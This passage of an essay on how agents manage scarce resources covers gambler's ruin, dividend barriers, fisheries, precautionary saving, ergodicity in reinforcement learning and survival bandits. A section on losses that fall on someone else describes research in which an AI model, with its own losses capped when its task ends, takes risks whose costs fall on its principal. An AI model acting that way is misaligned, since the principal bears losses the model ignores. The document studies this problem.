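| 0 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| 5 | 21 | 42 | 126 |
| 10 | 45 | 132 | 1,227 |
| 20 | 95 | 462 | 74,698 |

Lifetime grows with B at a different rate in each of the three columns. At p = 0.4 the agent receives 0.8 units per step on average and needs 1, so the store shrinks by an average of 0.2 units per step. Each extra unit of storage therefore adds about five steps, and lifetime grows linearly with B. At p = 0.5 the agent receives as much as it needs on average, so the store rises and falls without a trend. A random walk takes about four times as long to cover twice the distance, so lifetime grows with the square of B.

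At p = 0.6 the store tends to refill, so only a run of bad luck can empty it. Each extra unit makes such a run rarer by about the same factor, and the agent's lifetime therefore grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.5 per unit. The agent needs only about six more units to last ten times as long.

However large B is, a long enough series of bad steps will eventually occur, so an agent with a limited store is certain to be ruined. An unlimited store changes this only if p is above 0.5. Let u be the probability that the store ever falls one unit below its current level. It does so either at once, with probability q, or after a good step, in which case it must fall by two:

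u = q + pu²

The solutions are 1 and q/p, and q/p is the right one when p is above 0.5. From a store of s units, ruin requires s + 1 such falls, so its probability is (q/p)^(s+1). At p = 0.6 this is (2/3)^(s+1), which is two-thirds for an agent that starts with nothing and about 1.2% for one that starts with 10 units. An agent that survives long enough to build up a large store will probably never run out, so most of the danger comes early. At p = 0.5 ruin is certain even with unlimited storage capacity, although the expected time until it happens is infinite.

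### Paying the surplus out as reward

So far, the agent could only save its surplus. Suppose it can now exchange units from its store for reward, one for one, after meeting its need. Each unit it exchanges brings reward now but raises the chance of ruin, after which it can collect no more reward.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti posed this problem in 1957 for an insurance company that pays dividends to its shareholders. *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* (2008) describes his version, in which the company's surplus moves up or down by one unit at each step and the company maximises the expected discounted dividends it pays before ruin. De Finetti proved that the company should follow a barrier strategy, which means paying out only the surplus above a fixed level. This rule has the same form as constant escapement, but it applies to the agent's own store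 instead of the pool.

The best barrier b follows from the Bellman equation. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from a store of s units, with V(−1) = 0 for ruin. Below the barrier,

V(s) = γ[pV(s + 1) + qV(s − 1)]

and at the barrier the agent pays out the spare unit from a good step:

V(b) = p[1 + γV(b)] + qγV(b − 1)

The solution is V(s) = c·h(s + 1), where h(n) = r₁ⁿ − r₂ⁿ and r₁ and r₂ are the roots of γpr² − r + γq = 0. The equation at the barrier fixes the constant:

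c = 1/(γ[h(b + 2) − h(b + 1)])

The best barrier maximises c, so it minimises the difference in the bracket. For p = 0.6 and γ = 0.95, the roots are about 1.198 and 0.557, and the difference is 0.484 for b = 0, 0.421 for b = 1, 0.416 for b = 2 and 0.450 for b = 3. The difference is smallest at b = 2, so the agent should keep 2 units and pay out the rest.

A unit collected now is worth 1. If the agent stores it instead, it is worth about 1.16 as the first unit in the store, 1.01 as the second and 0.95 as the third. The third unit would still make ruin less likely, but not by enough to offset the delay in collecting it.

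With a barrier of 2 units, the agent's expected life is about 21 steps. With a barrier of 10, the same income would last it about 1,227 steps, roughly sixty times as long. If the agent starts with 10 units, the maximising policy is to pay out 8 immediately, and the whole plan is worth 11.9. If it paid out only what exceeded 10, the plan would be worth 5.3, less than half as much. The agent knows p exactly and takes ruin fully into account, so faulty learning or underestimated risk doesn't explain its choice. It gives up the longer life because discounting gives little weight to distant rewards; at γ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.6%.

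A more patient agent keeps far more, as the same calculation shows for other discount factors at p = 0.6:

| γ | Best barrier | Expected life from a full store |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.5 steps |
| 0.95 | 2 | 21 steps |
| 0.99 | 8 | 517 steps |
| 0.999 | 20 | 74,698 steps |

At γ = 0.999, the maximising agent would look like a sustaining one in most tests. But its barrier is still fixed, so it is certain to be ruined eventually, as it is for any γ below 1. Because ruin is certain, every fixed barrier scores zero under the average-reward criterion. An agent that raised its barrier slowly over time could do better, because it would have some chance of never being ruined. As long as it survived, it would collect its whole surplus, an average of 0.2 units per step.

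A designer who wants the agent to live longer at γ = 0.95 can also reward it for surviving. *Optimal dividend payment under time of ruin contraint* (2014) treats an insurer that maximises dividends subject to a condition on when ruin occurs. The condition adds the time that the company stays solvent to the objective, with weight Λ. If Λ is small, the best barrier may remain at zero. Above that range, each positive barrier is optimal for exactly one value of Λ. In the model here, a bonus of 1 unit of reward for each step lived raises the best barrier from 2 to 5 and the expected life from 21 steps to 126. To make a barrier of 10 optimal, the bonus has to be between about 13 and 23 units per step, although the agent's surplus averages only 0.2. Discounting makes distant bonuses nearly worthless, as it does distant payouts, so raising γ is a much easier way to get a long life.

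Hans Gerber solved the problem in 1969 for the standard insurance model, in which premiums come in steadily and claims of random size arrive at random times. The general solution is a band strategy, in which ranges of reserves where the company pays dividends alternate with ranges where it waits. *Convexity and smoothness of scale functions and de Finetti's control problem* (2008) notes that a barrier is not optimal for some distributions of claim sizes. According to *On optimality of the barrier strategy for a general Levy risk process* (2011), the bands reduce to a single barrier when claim sizes are exponentially distributed. Whether a barrier is optimal also depends on the reward being linear. *Risk-Sensitive Dividend Problems* (2013) reports that under an exponential utility of total dividends, one can expect the best policy not to be a barrier, and that the problem went years without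 a full solution.

### Randomness in the pool itself

The maximising agent kept 2 units only because it had a need to meet and ruin was final. Without those two conditions, and with a linear reward, noise alone doesn't justify a private buffer. A stored unit doesn't grow, so an agent that discounts should take its reward immediately.

A linear reward also makes the agent indifferent to noise in the growth of the pool, unless the noise changes the average. Tannira and Bettencourt give the condition for a resource whose growth rate has mean g and volatility σ. The agent should go on waiting as long as

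g − ησ²/2 > δ

where δ is the discount rate and η is the curvature of the reward. With a linear reward η is zero, and volatility drops out.

Volatility makes an agent with a curved reward hold less in the pool, because a bad outcome lowers its reward more than an equally large good one raises it. If the pool grows by an average of 6% a year with a volatility of 20%, an agent with η = 2 subtracts 4 percentage points from the growth rate, which leaves 2%. At a discount rate of 3%, it collects now, while an agent with a linear reward uses the full 6% and waits.

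Noise can reduce what a linear agent leaves too, if the pool has a cap. Suppose the growth factor of the 100-unit pool is 1 in bad years and 1.5 in good ones, with equal chances, so the average is still 1.25. At γ = 0.9, the agent left 80 units when growth was steady. With random growth, leaving more than 66.7 units adds nothing in a good year, because 66.7 units already grow to the cap, and the extra units don't grow in a bad year. The best escapement therefore falls to 66.7. The agent takes 33.3 units after a good year and nothing after a bad one, an average of 16.7 per step instead of 20.

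W. J. Reed's 1979 analysis of fisheries covers growth that slows smoothly as the stock increases. Chance multiplies each year's growth, and the owner maximises expected profit. A constant-escapement policy is still optimal, under conditions on catching costs. If catching costs nothing and even a bad year brings the stock back to at least the escapement z, every unit in the water next year is worth exactly 1 to the owner. The condition for z is then

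γ × E[Z] × h'(z) = 1

where Z is the random factor and E[Z] is its mean. At a mean of 1 this is the deterministic condition, and the owner leaves the same number of fish as if every year were average. Only the catch varies. If bad years can push the stock below z, the owner has to close the fishery until it recovers. An extra fish in the water then also shortens the closure, which makes it worth more than 1 in those years and raises the best escapement.

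If a resource can collapse irreversibly, an agent with a linear reward has a stronger reason to leave more of it unharvested, provided that a larger stock makes collapse less likely. The agent can then reduce the risk by taking less. A constant risk of collapse only adds to the discounting of future reward.

Take the logistic fishery with a capacity of 100 and r = 0.25, and suppose that a stock held at z collapses for good at a rate of e^(−z/10) per year. That is about 1 in 55 years at z = 40 and 1 in 150 at z = 50. From a full stock, the owner catches 100 − z fish at once and then the yearly growth until the collapse, so the value of the fishery is

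(100 − z) + 0.25z(1 − z/100)/(δ + e^(−z/10))

| Objective | Best stock | Expected time to collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted profit at 5%, ignoring the risk | 40 | 55 years |
| Discounted profit at 5%, allowing for the risk | 52 | 180 years |
| Total catch before collapse, without discounting | 91 | about 9,000 years |

At a stock of 91 the yearly catch is only about a third of the maximum, but the fishery lasts so much longer that the total catch is far higher. In the 1990s, Russell Lande, Steinar Engen and Bernt-Erik Sæther studied how to maximise the expected total catch before extinction for populations that fluctuate at random and must eventually die out. They found that the best rule is to harvest as fast as possible when the stock is above a threshold and not at all when it is below.

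The storage model with p = 0.6 behaves the same way without discounting. Raising the barrier always increases the total payout before ruin, so no finite barrier is best unless the store has a maximum size. If it has one, the agent should pay out only what would otherwise overflow. The 5% discount rate in the fishery shortens the expected life of the resource by a factor of about 50, which is a similar but milder effect than γ = 0.95 had in de Finetti's problem.

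### Saving against bad draws

Economists have studied private stores mostly as household savings. A household with an uncertain income is like the agent with random renewal, except that the household usually has some choice about how much to consume.

Suppose an agent consumes at two steps, doesn't discount, and can carry units over without loss. It receives 10 units now and either 5 or 15 at the next step, with equal chances. With a linear reward it has no reason to save. With a logarithmic one, the best amount to save, s, makes an extra unit worth as much now as it is expected to be worth later:

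1/(10 − s) = ½[1/(5 + s) + 1/(15 + s)]

The solution is to save about 1.1 units. If the second income is 2 or 18 instead, the agent saves about 2.5. Its expected income hasn't changed, so the uncertainty accounts for all of this saving.

Diminishing returns alone do not make an agent store extra as a precaution. Under a quadratic reward such as 40x − x², the value of an extra unit falls along a straight line as consumption rises, so a shortfall of 5 raises that value by exactly as much as a windfall of 5 lowers it. The two effects cancel, and the agent stores nothing extra. The missing property is that the value of an extra unit must rise faster and faster as consumption falls, as it does with a logarithmic reward. Miles Kimball named this property prudence in 1990.

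An agent without prudence may still save if it can't borrow. Suppose the reward is quadratic and the agent's income over three steps is 10, then either 5 or 15, then 10. If the agent can borrow, it saves nothing at the first step, because it can make up for a low income at the second step by borrowing against the third. If it can't borrow, it can only add to a low second income from its savings, so it saves about 0.7 at the first step.

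Duffy and Orland (2025), in *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings*, tested both causes in a lab experiment with paid students. Each student played 30 three-period lives and could borrow in the second period in half of them. Incomes were random and averaged 70 per period, ranging from 35 to 105 for some students and from 60 to 80 for others. Each student's payoff was logarithmic in consumption. Most of the model's predictions about income variability held, but students didn't save more in the first period when they knew they couldn't borrow in the second. Duffy and Orland mainly attribute this to many people avoiding debt even when they can borrow, so that a ban on borrowing changes little for them. Students who did better on a test of reflective thinking followed the theory more closely, and all students came closer to it with practice.

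The size of the buffer such an agent keeps over a long life depends on its patience. In *Saving and Liquidity Constraints*, Deaton (1989) analysed a consumer who can't borrow and who discounts the future at a higher rate than savings earn. The best policy is to spend everything when cash on hand (current income plus remaining savings) is below a critical level, and to save part of it when it is above that level.

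Deaton simulated 200 periods with independent incomes that averaged 100 and had a standard deviation of 10. Consumption had a standard deviation of 4.9, so the store removed about half of the variation, although it usually held less than 10 units and repeatedly ran out. The consumer can always keep consumption from rising too high by storing the excess, but can't keep it from falling once the store is empty.

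In Deaton's model, running out is tolerable because income never falls below a positive floor, so an empty store only means consuming less for a period. An empty store would ruin the agent with a fixed need, so the small buffers that economists find optimal don't carry over to an agent that has to survive on its store. Deaton notes that a more uncertain income, such as one that mixes employment with unemployment, can make an empty store very rare.

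In Carroll (1992), consumers have a target level of wealth. They save when wealth is below the target, because fear of a bad draw outweighs impatience, and spend it down when it is above, because impatience outweighs fear. A consumer who becomes more pessimistic about unemployment raises the target and saves until wealth reaches it.

This kind of set point exists only because the consumer is impatient. In Deaton's model, a consumer whose discount rate is below the interest rate accumulates without limit. *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* also makes sufficient impatience a condition for buffer-stock behaviour. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) sets out stricter "growth impatience" conditions that guarantee a target. If designers make an agent very patient so that it will spare the pool, there may be no level at which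 it stops adding to its own store.

### Long droughts

In the calculations for the storage model, each step's inflow was independent of the last, but real shortages tend to persist. Suppose the weather can change only every five steps, so that good and bad steps come in spells of five, with the same chances as before. A store of 10 units now covers only two bad spells. At p = 0.6, the agent's expected life falls from 1,227 steps to about 99, although its average income is unchanged. To survive as many spells as it previously survived steps, the agent would need a store of 50.

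Deaton found that a buffer is less effective and more expensive when income is more persistent, meaning that one period's income is more strongly correlated with the next period's. At a correlation of zero, the consumer's spending varied half as much as income. At 0.7 it varied 78% as much, and at 0.9 it varied 94% as much. When income follows a random walk, so that every change is permanent, an impatient consumer who can't borrow typically does best to spend each period's income and store nothing.

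Persistence has the opposite effect in electricity storage. Keske, Steffen and Parsons (2026), in *How Uncertainty Shapes Electricity Storage Decisions*, model a power grid with constant demand and random renewable supply. They vary how quickly supply returns to its average after a shock, from about a day to two weeks, while holding its long-run distribution fixed. Slower recovery makes droughts rarer but longer, and the longer droughts give the operator more reason to keep the battery nearly full.

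The two results differ because a shortage does more harm in one case than in the other. Deaton's consumer can respond to a long slump by spending less, and it prefers to spend now rather than later, so saving enough to cover the slump isn't worthwhile. The grid has to meet a fixed demand or cut customers off, much as the agent with a fixed need has to eat. In both cases, longer droughts call for a larger store to give the same protection, but the larger store is worth building only if running short would be very harmful.

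Keske and colleagues also found that a unit of stored energy is worth less as the battery fills. If the grid has two stores, the best plan uses the more efficient one for routine surpluses and the one that can supply power for longer when a shortage threatens. The best plan can also involve charging one while discharging the other.

### What limits the store

Each additional unit of storage prevents fewer shortages than the last, so even a small cost eventually makes a larger store not worth having.

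Ait El Mahjoub and Fourneau (2024), in *A slot-based energy storage decision-making approach for optimal Off-Grid telecommunication operator*, describe a system with several of these problems at once. A solar panel charges a battery that powers part of an off-grid mobile network. The amount of energy arriving each hour is random and depends on the time of day, and the panel sometimes breaks down. The operator can sell a battery once its charge passes a threshold, but then has to start again with an empty one. The operator receives a reward for sales and a penalty whenever a job needs energy and the battery is empty, or energy arrives and the battery has no room for it. The operator maximises its average reward.

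This is de Finetti's choice between paying out and staying solvent, except that the operator sells the whole store at once instead of selling only the surplus, and running out delays a job instead of ending the operation.

The same change to the storage model shows how a cost fixes the best size. Suppose the agent survives a bad step with an empty store but misses its need at that step. In the long run, the chance of finding the store at level i is proportional to (p/q)^i. At p = 0.6, the agent then misses its need in a share of steps equal to

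0.2/(1.5^(B+1) − 1)

The chance of a miss on each step is 8% with a store of 2 units and 0.23% with a store of 10. Suppose each miss reduces reward by 10, and each unit of capacity reduces it by 0.01 per step, whether full or empty. The tenth unit of capacity prevents an average loss of 0.012 per step and the eleventh only 0.008, so the best store has 10 units. If each miss reduced reward by 100, the best store would have only 16. The best size grows with the logarithm of the loss per miss, so a designer who greatly overestimates that loss will choose a store that is only moderately too large.

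That is true only while income exceeds need on average. At p = 0.4 the agent receives only 0.8 units per step, so it misses at least 20% of its needs however large its store is. A store can save surplus for later shortages, but it can't make up for a lasting deficit.

Losses in storage can turn a surplus into such a deficit. If only a share e of each unit put into the store comes out again, the average change in the store at p = 0.6 is 0.6e − 0.4 per step. When e is below two thirds, the store drains on average, and a larger store extends the agent's life only linearly, as at p = 0.4.

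Decay limits the store even when capacity is unlimited. If the store loses a fraction d of its contents per step, it stops growing on average at 0.2/d, where the loss equals the surplus of 0.2. That level is 10 units if 2% decays per step and 2 units if 10% does. Even an unbroken run of good steps can't raise the store above 1/d, where decay removes the whole unit that each good step adds. An agent with a fixed need and a decaying store is therefore certain to be ruined eventually. Without decay, an agent with p = 0.6, unlimited capacity and 10 units to start with would have almost a 99% chance of lasting forever.

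## Choosing when running out is final

An agent with a store can decide how much to keep, and often it can also choose between a steady income and a riskier one with a higher average. The average is a poor guide to this choice when the agent has only one life. In the storage model with p = 0.5 and unlimited capacity, for example, the average lifetime was infinite, yet every agent eventually ran out.

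### When one run doesn't match the average

An observer can average an agent's reward over many copies of the agent at one step, or over time for a single copy. The reward process is ergodic if the two averages agree, as they do in the environment with a prosperous and a degraded state. There, an agent that presses hard whenever it can spends two thirds of its time in the prosperous state, and after a while about two thirds of any large group of copies are in that state too.

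*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) describes a repeated coin toss that multiplies an agent's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But in a long run heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.95, which is a loss of about 5% a round.

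If many agents each start with 100 units and play 100 rounds, their average wealth should be about 13,150 units. The median agent ends with about half a unit, and only 14% end with more than they started with. More than half of the average comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which happen about once in 60,000 tries.

An agent that maximises its expected wealth accepts the gamble at every round. If it can choose what fraction α of its wealth to stake, the expected factor is 1 + 0.05α, so it stakes everything. The typical factor is

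√[(1 + 0.5α)(1 − 0.4α)]

which is largest at α = 0.25, where wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. An agent that stakes more than half of its wealth each time loses in the long run.

### Learning algorithms that follow the average

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reviews what this means for trained agents, starting with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

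A longer horizon is enough to correct this mistake. From 23 trips onwards, the safe route also has the higher expected total. If the robot uses the time saved on the direct route to make twice as many trips, the safe route pulls ahead only after about 1,900 steps. The safe route is also better under the average-reward criterion, because a destroyed robot's average reward falls to zero in the long run.

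The coin toss is harder, because staking everything has the highest expected wealth at every horizon. Baumann and colleagues show ten simulated agents that stake everything, and all end up with almost nothing. PPO, the algorithm that stayed too long in the foraging experiment, learned a less extreme policy, but its agents still finished with less than they started with. Baumann and colleagues argue that average-reward learning would fail too, because it takes an expected value before averaging over time.

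An ergodic policy can still be unsafe. The looser of the tutorial's two definitions compares the averages only in the limit. The robot on the direct route meets that definition because both of its averages fall to zero.

The tutorial reviews three remedies. One trains the agent on changes in a function h of its accumulated return, instead of on the rewards. For the coin toss, the logarithm is a suitable h. Heads then counts as +0.41 and tails as −0.51, so staking everything loses 0.05 per round on average. The algorithm doesn't need to be given the rules of the gamble. It records how the size of the rewards varies with the accumulated return, then estimates an h that makes the changes about equally variable at every level. With this h, PPO learned a winning policy. The method needs a whole run of returns to estimate h, so it can't be used with many algorithms that learn after every step.

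Another remedy adds the long-run growth rate G to the objective:

(1 − λ) × expected discounted return + λG

The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. The algorithm estimates G from the geometric mean over the most recent steps of a single run. With λ = 1, it also learned to win the coin toss. So far, it works only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions.

The remaining remedy, temporal training, leaves the reward unchanged and makes the agent face the same choice many times within one episode, with its wealth carried forward from each choice to the next. Suppose the agent can either keep its wealth or take a gamble that multiplies it by 0.6 with probability p and by 1.5 otherwise. An agent that maximises expected wealth gambles whenever p is below 56%, while one that maximises long-run growth gambles only when p is below 44%. Baumann and colleagues report that temporal training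 moves the agent's switching point from about 56% to about 44%.

But repeating the gamble doesn't change which action has the higher expected wealth. Temporal training presumably works because the lucky runs that account for the average are too rare to appear in it. An agent trained on enough runs to include them might go back to gambling. Researchers have tested the three remedies only on fairly simple tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

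### Whether expected utility already covers this

Economists have long used expected utility theory to explain why someone would refuse the coin toss. In this theory, a person maximises the average of a function of wealth, called a utility function, instead of average wealth. If the function is logarithmic, the person refuses to stake everything, for the same reason as the agent trained on changes in the logarithm.

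Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reject the claim that economics overlooked the ergodicity problem. Expected utility theory can describe a choice made only once, so it doesn't assume that anything averages out over time. They also argue that growth rates can give absurd advice. In their example, a person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a tiny fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of multiplying it by 10^(−200,000). Almost everyone would choose B, which leads to $10 million with a probability above 99.9%. But A has the higher average growth rate, because B's rare disaster is so extreme.

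A person with logarithmic utility would also choose A, so the example counts against that utility function too. Expected utility theory can avoid this result with a utility function that doesn't fall without limit. Peters and Adamou's criterion concerns what happens after a long enough time. B's disasters would make it the worse process over hundreds of thousands of rounds, but three rounds are far too few for this.

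Peters and Adamou accept that the two theories lead to the same choices when the utility function is the one that makes growth ergodic. That function is linear if gains and losses add to wealth and logarithmic if they multiply it, as Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) had already proposed in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*. In expected utility theory, the function describes a person's tastes. Peters and Adamou instead derive it from how wealth changes, so they predict that the same person will seem more cautious when gambles multiply wealth than when they add to it.

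*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) reports an experiment that found this shift. Participants made 312 choices between fifty-fifty gambles under each kind of dynamics. Doctor and colleagues question the interpretation. Only ten choices in each treatment, picked at random, counted towards the payment, which was capped at about $560. Compound growth is also harder to judge, and people tend to be more cautious when they don't understand the odds. The experiment shows that the dynamics affect people's choices, but it doesn't establish that they were maximising long-run growth.

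A designer has to choose an agent's objective under either theory, and both imply that a linear objective is a bad choice if the agent's wealth is meant to last through repeated multiplicative gambles. A logarithmic objective gives zero wealth a utility of minus infinity. This doesn't matter in the coin toss, where wealth never reaches zero, but when every policy carries some risk of ruin, every policy scores minus infinity and the objective can't rank them.

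### Survival bandits

This situation arises in survival bandits, which Perotto and colleagues posed as an open problem in 2019. These are bandit problems in which payoffs can be negative and all of them go into the agent's budget:

new budget = old budget + reward

If the budget falls to zero or below, the run ends.

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, give the example of a drug trial that stops if the patients' total results become too poor. They prove that no policy can keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of steps T in every survival bandit problem, although good policies for ordinary bandits can do so. Survival problems are harder because learning is most dangerous at the beginning, when the budget is small.

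Suppose the agent starts with 1 unit. One arm gives +1 with a probability of 90% and −1 otherwise, and the other gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent doesn't know which is which. If it starts with the better arm and stays with it, its chance of ruin is about 11%. If it tries the worse arm once and then switches for good, the chance is about 51%. The better arm gives 0.8 per step on average, so that single pull reduces expected reward over T steps by about 0.3T. In an ordinary bandit problem, the same pull would reduce it by less than 1 unit.

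Since the agent can't avoid this risk in every case, Riou and colleagues look for policies that can't be improved on one problem without doing worse on another. Such a policy has to rely at first on arms that seem good, explore once it has built up a reserve, and then return to the best arm it has found. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) instead changes the objective to include both cumulative reward and the avoidance of ruin, with a parameter λ that sets how strongly the agent avoids ruin.

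### Cautious with time left, reckless near the end

An agent can also change its attitude to risk without any such parameter. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* analyses an agent that knows all the probabilities and simply maximises its total reward over a fixed number of steps. As in a survival bandit, rewards feed its budget b, and play stops at zero. The agent can't lose more than it has, so a reward of R counts as max(−b, R). Its value at step t is

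v_t(b) = expected value of max(−b, R) + expected value of v_(t+1)(b')

where b' is the next budget and the second term counts only outcomes that the agent survives. The cap on losses in the first term encourages risk, like the limited liability of a company's shareholders. The second term encourages caution, because a ruined agent collects nothing more.

The paper's main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining patience. A satisfied user is worth 10, a neutral user 1, a dissatisfied user −20 and a very dissatisfied user −100.

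| Action | Possible rewards | Average | Average with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant loses only 10 in either bad outcome, so it gives the very detailed answer. It does the same in the last round at any budget below 50. With many rounds left and a low budget, it asks for more detail, because the few units it could gain now aren't worth the risk of losing all its future reward. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer, which has the highest average. In the paper's calculations, the assistant stops taking the risky action between 100 and 200 rounds.

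The paper proves versions of all three results for general problems. An agent whose budget exceeds the largest loss it could suffer over the remaining steps always picks the action with the highest average reward. At low budgets, it picks the action most likely to survive the next step if

β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min)/v_max

Here β is the safest action's smallest advantage in survival probability over any other action, and ε is the largest amount of capped reward the agent gives up by choosing it. v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest values of continuing, across the budgets the agent might have. v_max grows with the horizon, and if the gap between v_max and v_min grows more slowly, even a slight survival advantage is enough to favour the safest action. Near the last step, little future value remains to protect, and an agent with a small enough budget picks the action with the largest possible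 gain, however large the possible loss.

A coin game in the paper shows that maximising expected final wealth can favour a riskier coin with a lower average payoff. The player starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal chances. Over T rounds, a player who always picks silver ends with 1 + T dollars. One who flips gold once and then picks silver ends with 10 + T dollars half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of (10 + T)/2. Starting with gold gives the higher expected final wealth when there are fewer than eight rounds. In a three-round game, the best plan starts with gold and has an expected final wealth of $6.88, although half of the players who follow it go broke on the first flip.

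The paper also reports a small test in which five language models from 2024 and 2025 chose their first coin. All five picked silver in a ten-round game. In a three-round game, the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked gold when prompted to take their time and silver when prompted to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, picked silver.

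The paper doesn't claim statistical significance for this test. The prompt also doesn't specify whether a player who loses $10 with only $1 still owes the other $9. If the debt counts, silver is the right choice in the short game too. GPT-4o took the balance after the loss to be −$9, while o3 took it to be zero, so some of the difference between models may come from how they read the rules.

### Losses that fall on someone else

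The cap on losses may apply only to the agent. If a trading agent bankrupts its owner's company, the agent's task ends but the owner still has the debts. The paper uses "principal" for the person or organisation an agent works for. In the last round with a budget of 10, a principal who bears the full losses wants the moderate answer, worth 7 on average, but the assistant gives the very detailed one, worth 4.5 to the principal. The reward for each outcome is exactly what the principal wanted, so the gap between goal and behaviour comes entirely from the rule that ends the task.

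A larger penalty wouldn't change the assistant's choice. If the reward for a very dissatisfied user fell from −100 to −1,000, an assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose only 10. The paper proves that the principal can rule out a bad outcome by raising the rewards for outcomes of a different action, as long as the two actions share no outcomes. Here the principal could raise the reward for a neutral user from 1 to just above 9, and the assistant would ask for more detail.

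Asking for more detail protects the user from the worst outcome, but it is worth only 1 to the principal, less than the risky answer it replaces. Getting the assistant to choose the moderate answer is harder, because that answer has the same good outcome as the very detailed one. With the other rewards unchanged, the principal would have to give the assistant a positive reward for leaving the user dissatisfied.

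If the principal cares about a longer future than the agent plans for, the agent also takes risks that the principal would avoid. A longer planning horizon reduces this problem. The paper estimates that the number of extra steps needed is roughly proportional to the value at stake divided by the safer action's advantage in survival probability, so the agent may need a much longer horizon to choose an action that is only slightly safer. These results assume an agent that plans perfectly with known probabilities and a single resource. An agent that is still learning might not find the loophole.

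### A hungry animal's choice

Biologists have studied a similar choice in animals. According to the energy-budget rule, an animal that expects to get enough food should prefer a steady source, while one that expects to fall short should prefer a variable source with the same average. Suppose a bird has time for four more visits before a cold night and will survive only if it collects enough seeds by dark. A steady patch gives 5 seeds per visit, and a variable patch gives 0 or 10 with equal chances.

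| Seeds needed | Chance of survival, always steady | Always variable | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 69% | 100% |
| 25 | 0% | 31% | 62.5% |

If the bird needs 25 seeds, it can't survive on the steady patch alone, because four visits yield only 20. The bird does best by trying the variable patch first. If it finds 10 seeds, it needs 15 more from three visits and can switch to the steady patch. If it finds nothing, it still has a 25% chance of surviving if it visits the variable patch twice more and the steady patch once.

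The bird gambles because the safe option means certain death. The player who picks the gold coin also prefers the variable option, but that choice reduces its chance of surviving. An observer who saw only the preference for risk couldn't tell whether an agent was trying to survive or taking advantage of a cap on its losses.

Caraco and colleagues first found support for the rule in yellow-eyed juncos, small birds that preferred a steady supply of seeds when well fed and a variable one when short of energy. Later evidence is weaker. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* describes an extensive literature with only weak support for the rule. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice choosing between steady and variable amounts of sugar solution were indifferent to risk when sated and avoided it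 when hungry or thirsty, the opposite of what the rule predicts. Hunger in a laboratory may be a poor test, though, if the animal has no reason to expect to starve.

*Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* found partial support for the rule. When the patches were close together, rats left the variable ones sooner than the steady ones. When travel took longer and food was harder to get, they stayed equally long in both. The rats tolerated more risk in the poorer environment, as the rule suggests, but they never came to prefer the variable patches.

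The results may be mixed because researchers have applied the rule too simply. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a revision by Lim and colleagues in which animals become indifferent to risk again at very low and very high energy budgets. This might happen because the choice of patch doesn't affect survival at those extremes. If the bird needs 45 seeds, neither patch can provide enough, and if it already has enough, it will survive whichever patch it visits.

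## Agents that aim for enough instead of more

A bird that has found enough seeds for the night gains nothing from finding more. Most of the agents described so far had no such limit, because every extra unit they took increased their return. Homeostatic reinforcement learning builds the limit into the reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) uses it to explain how animals learn to keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within safe bounds. The paper draws on the psychologist Clark Hull's 1943 proposal that animals act to reduce their needs.

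### Reward as the relief of a need

The set point is the ideal level of an internal quantity, such as stored energy. The drive D measures how far the agent is from its set point, and is zero when the agent is there. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

D_t is the drive before the action, D_{t+1} is the drive after it, and β is a positive constant that scales the reward. An action that increases the drive therefore gives a negative reward.

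In this example and all those below, the set point is 10 units of energy, the drive is the squared distance from it, and β is 1. Suppose a meal adds 4 units.

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 6 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same meal is worth 64 to a starving agent, 16 to a slightly hungry one and a negative amount to a full one. The agent has to observe its own energy to learn this.

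### Why the return has a ceiling

Without discounting, the rewards over T steps add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

In the sum of rewards, each drive value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the total fall in drive remains. The drive can't go below zero, so the return can't exceed D₀. An agent that starts with no energy can earn at most 100, however many meals it eats. If it burns 4 units after reaching its set point, it loses 16, and the next meal only restores that.

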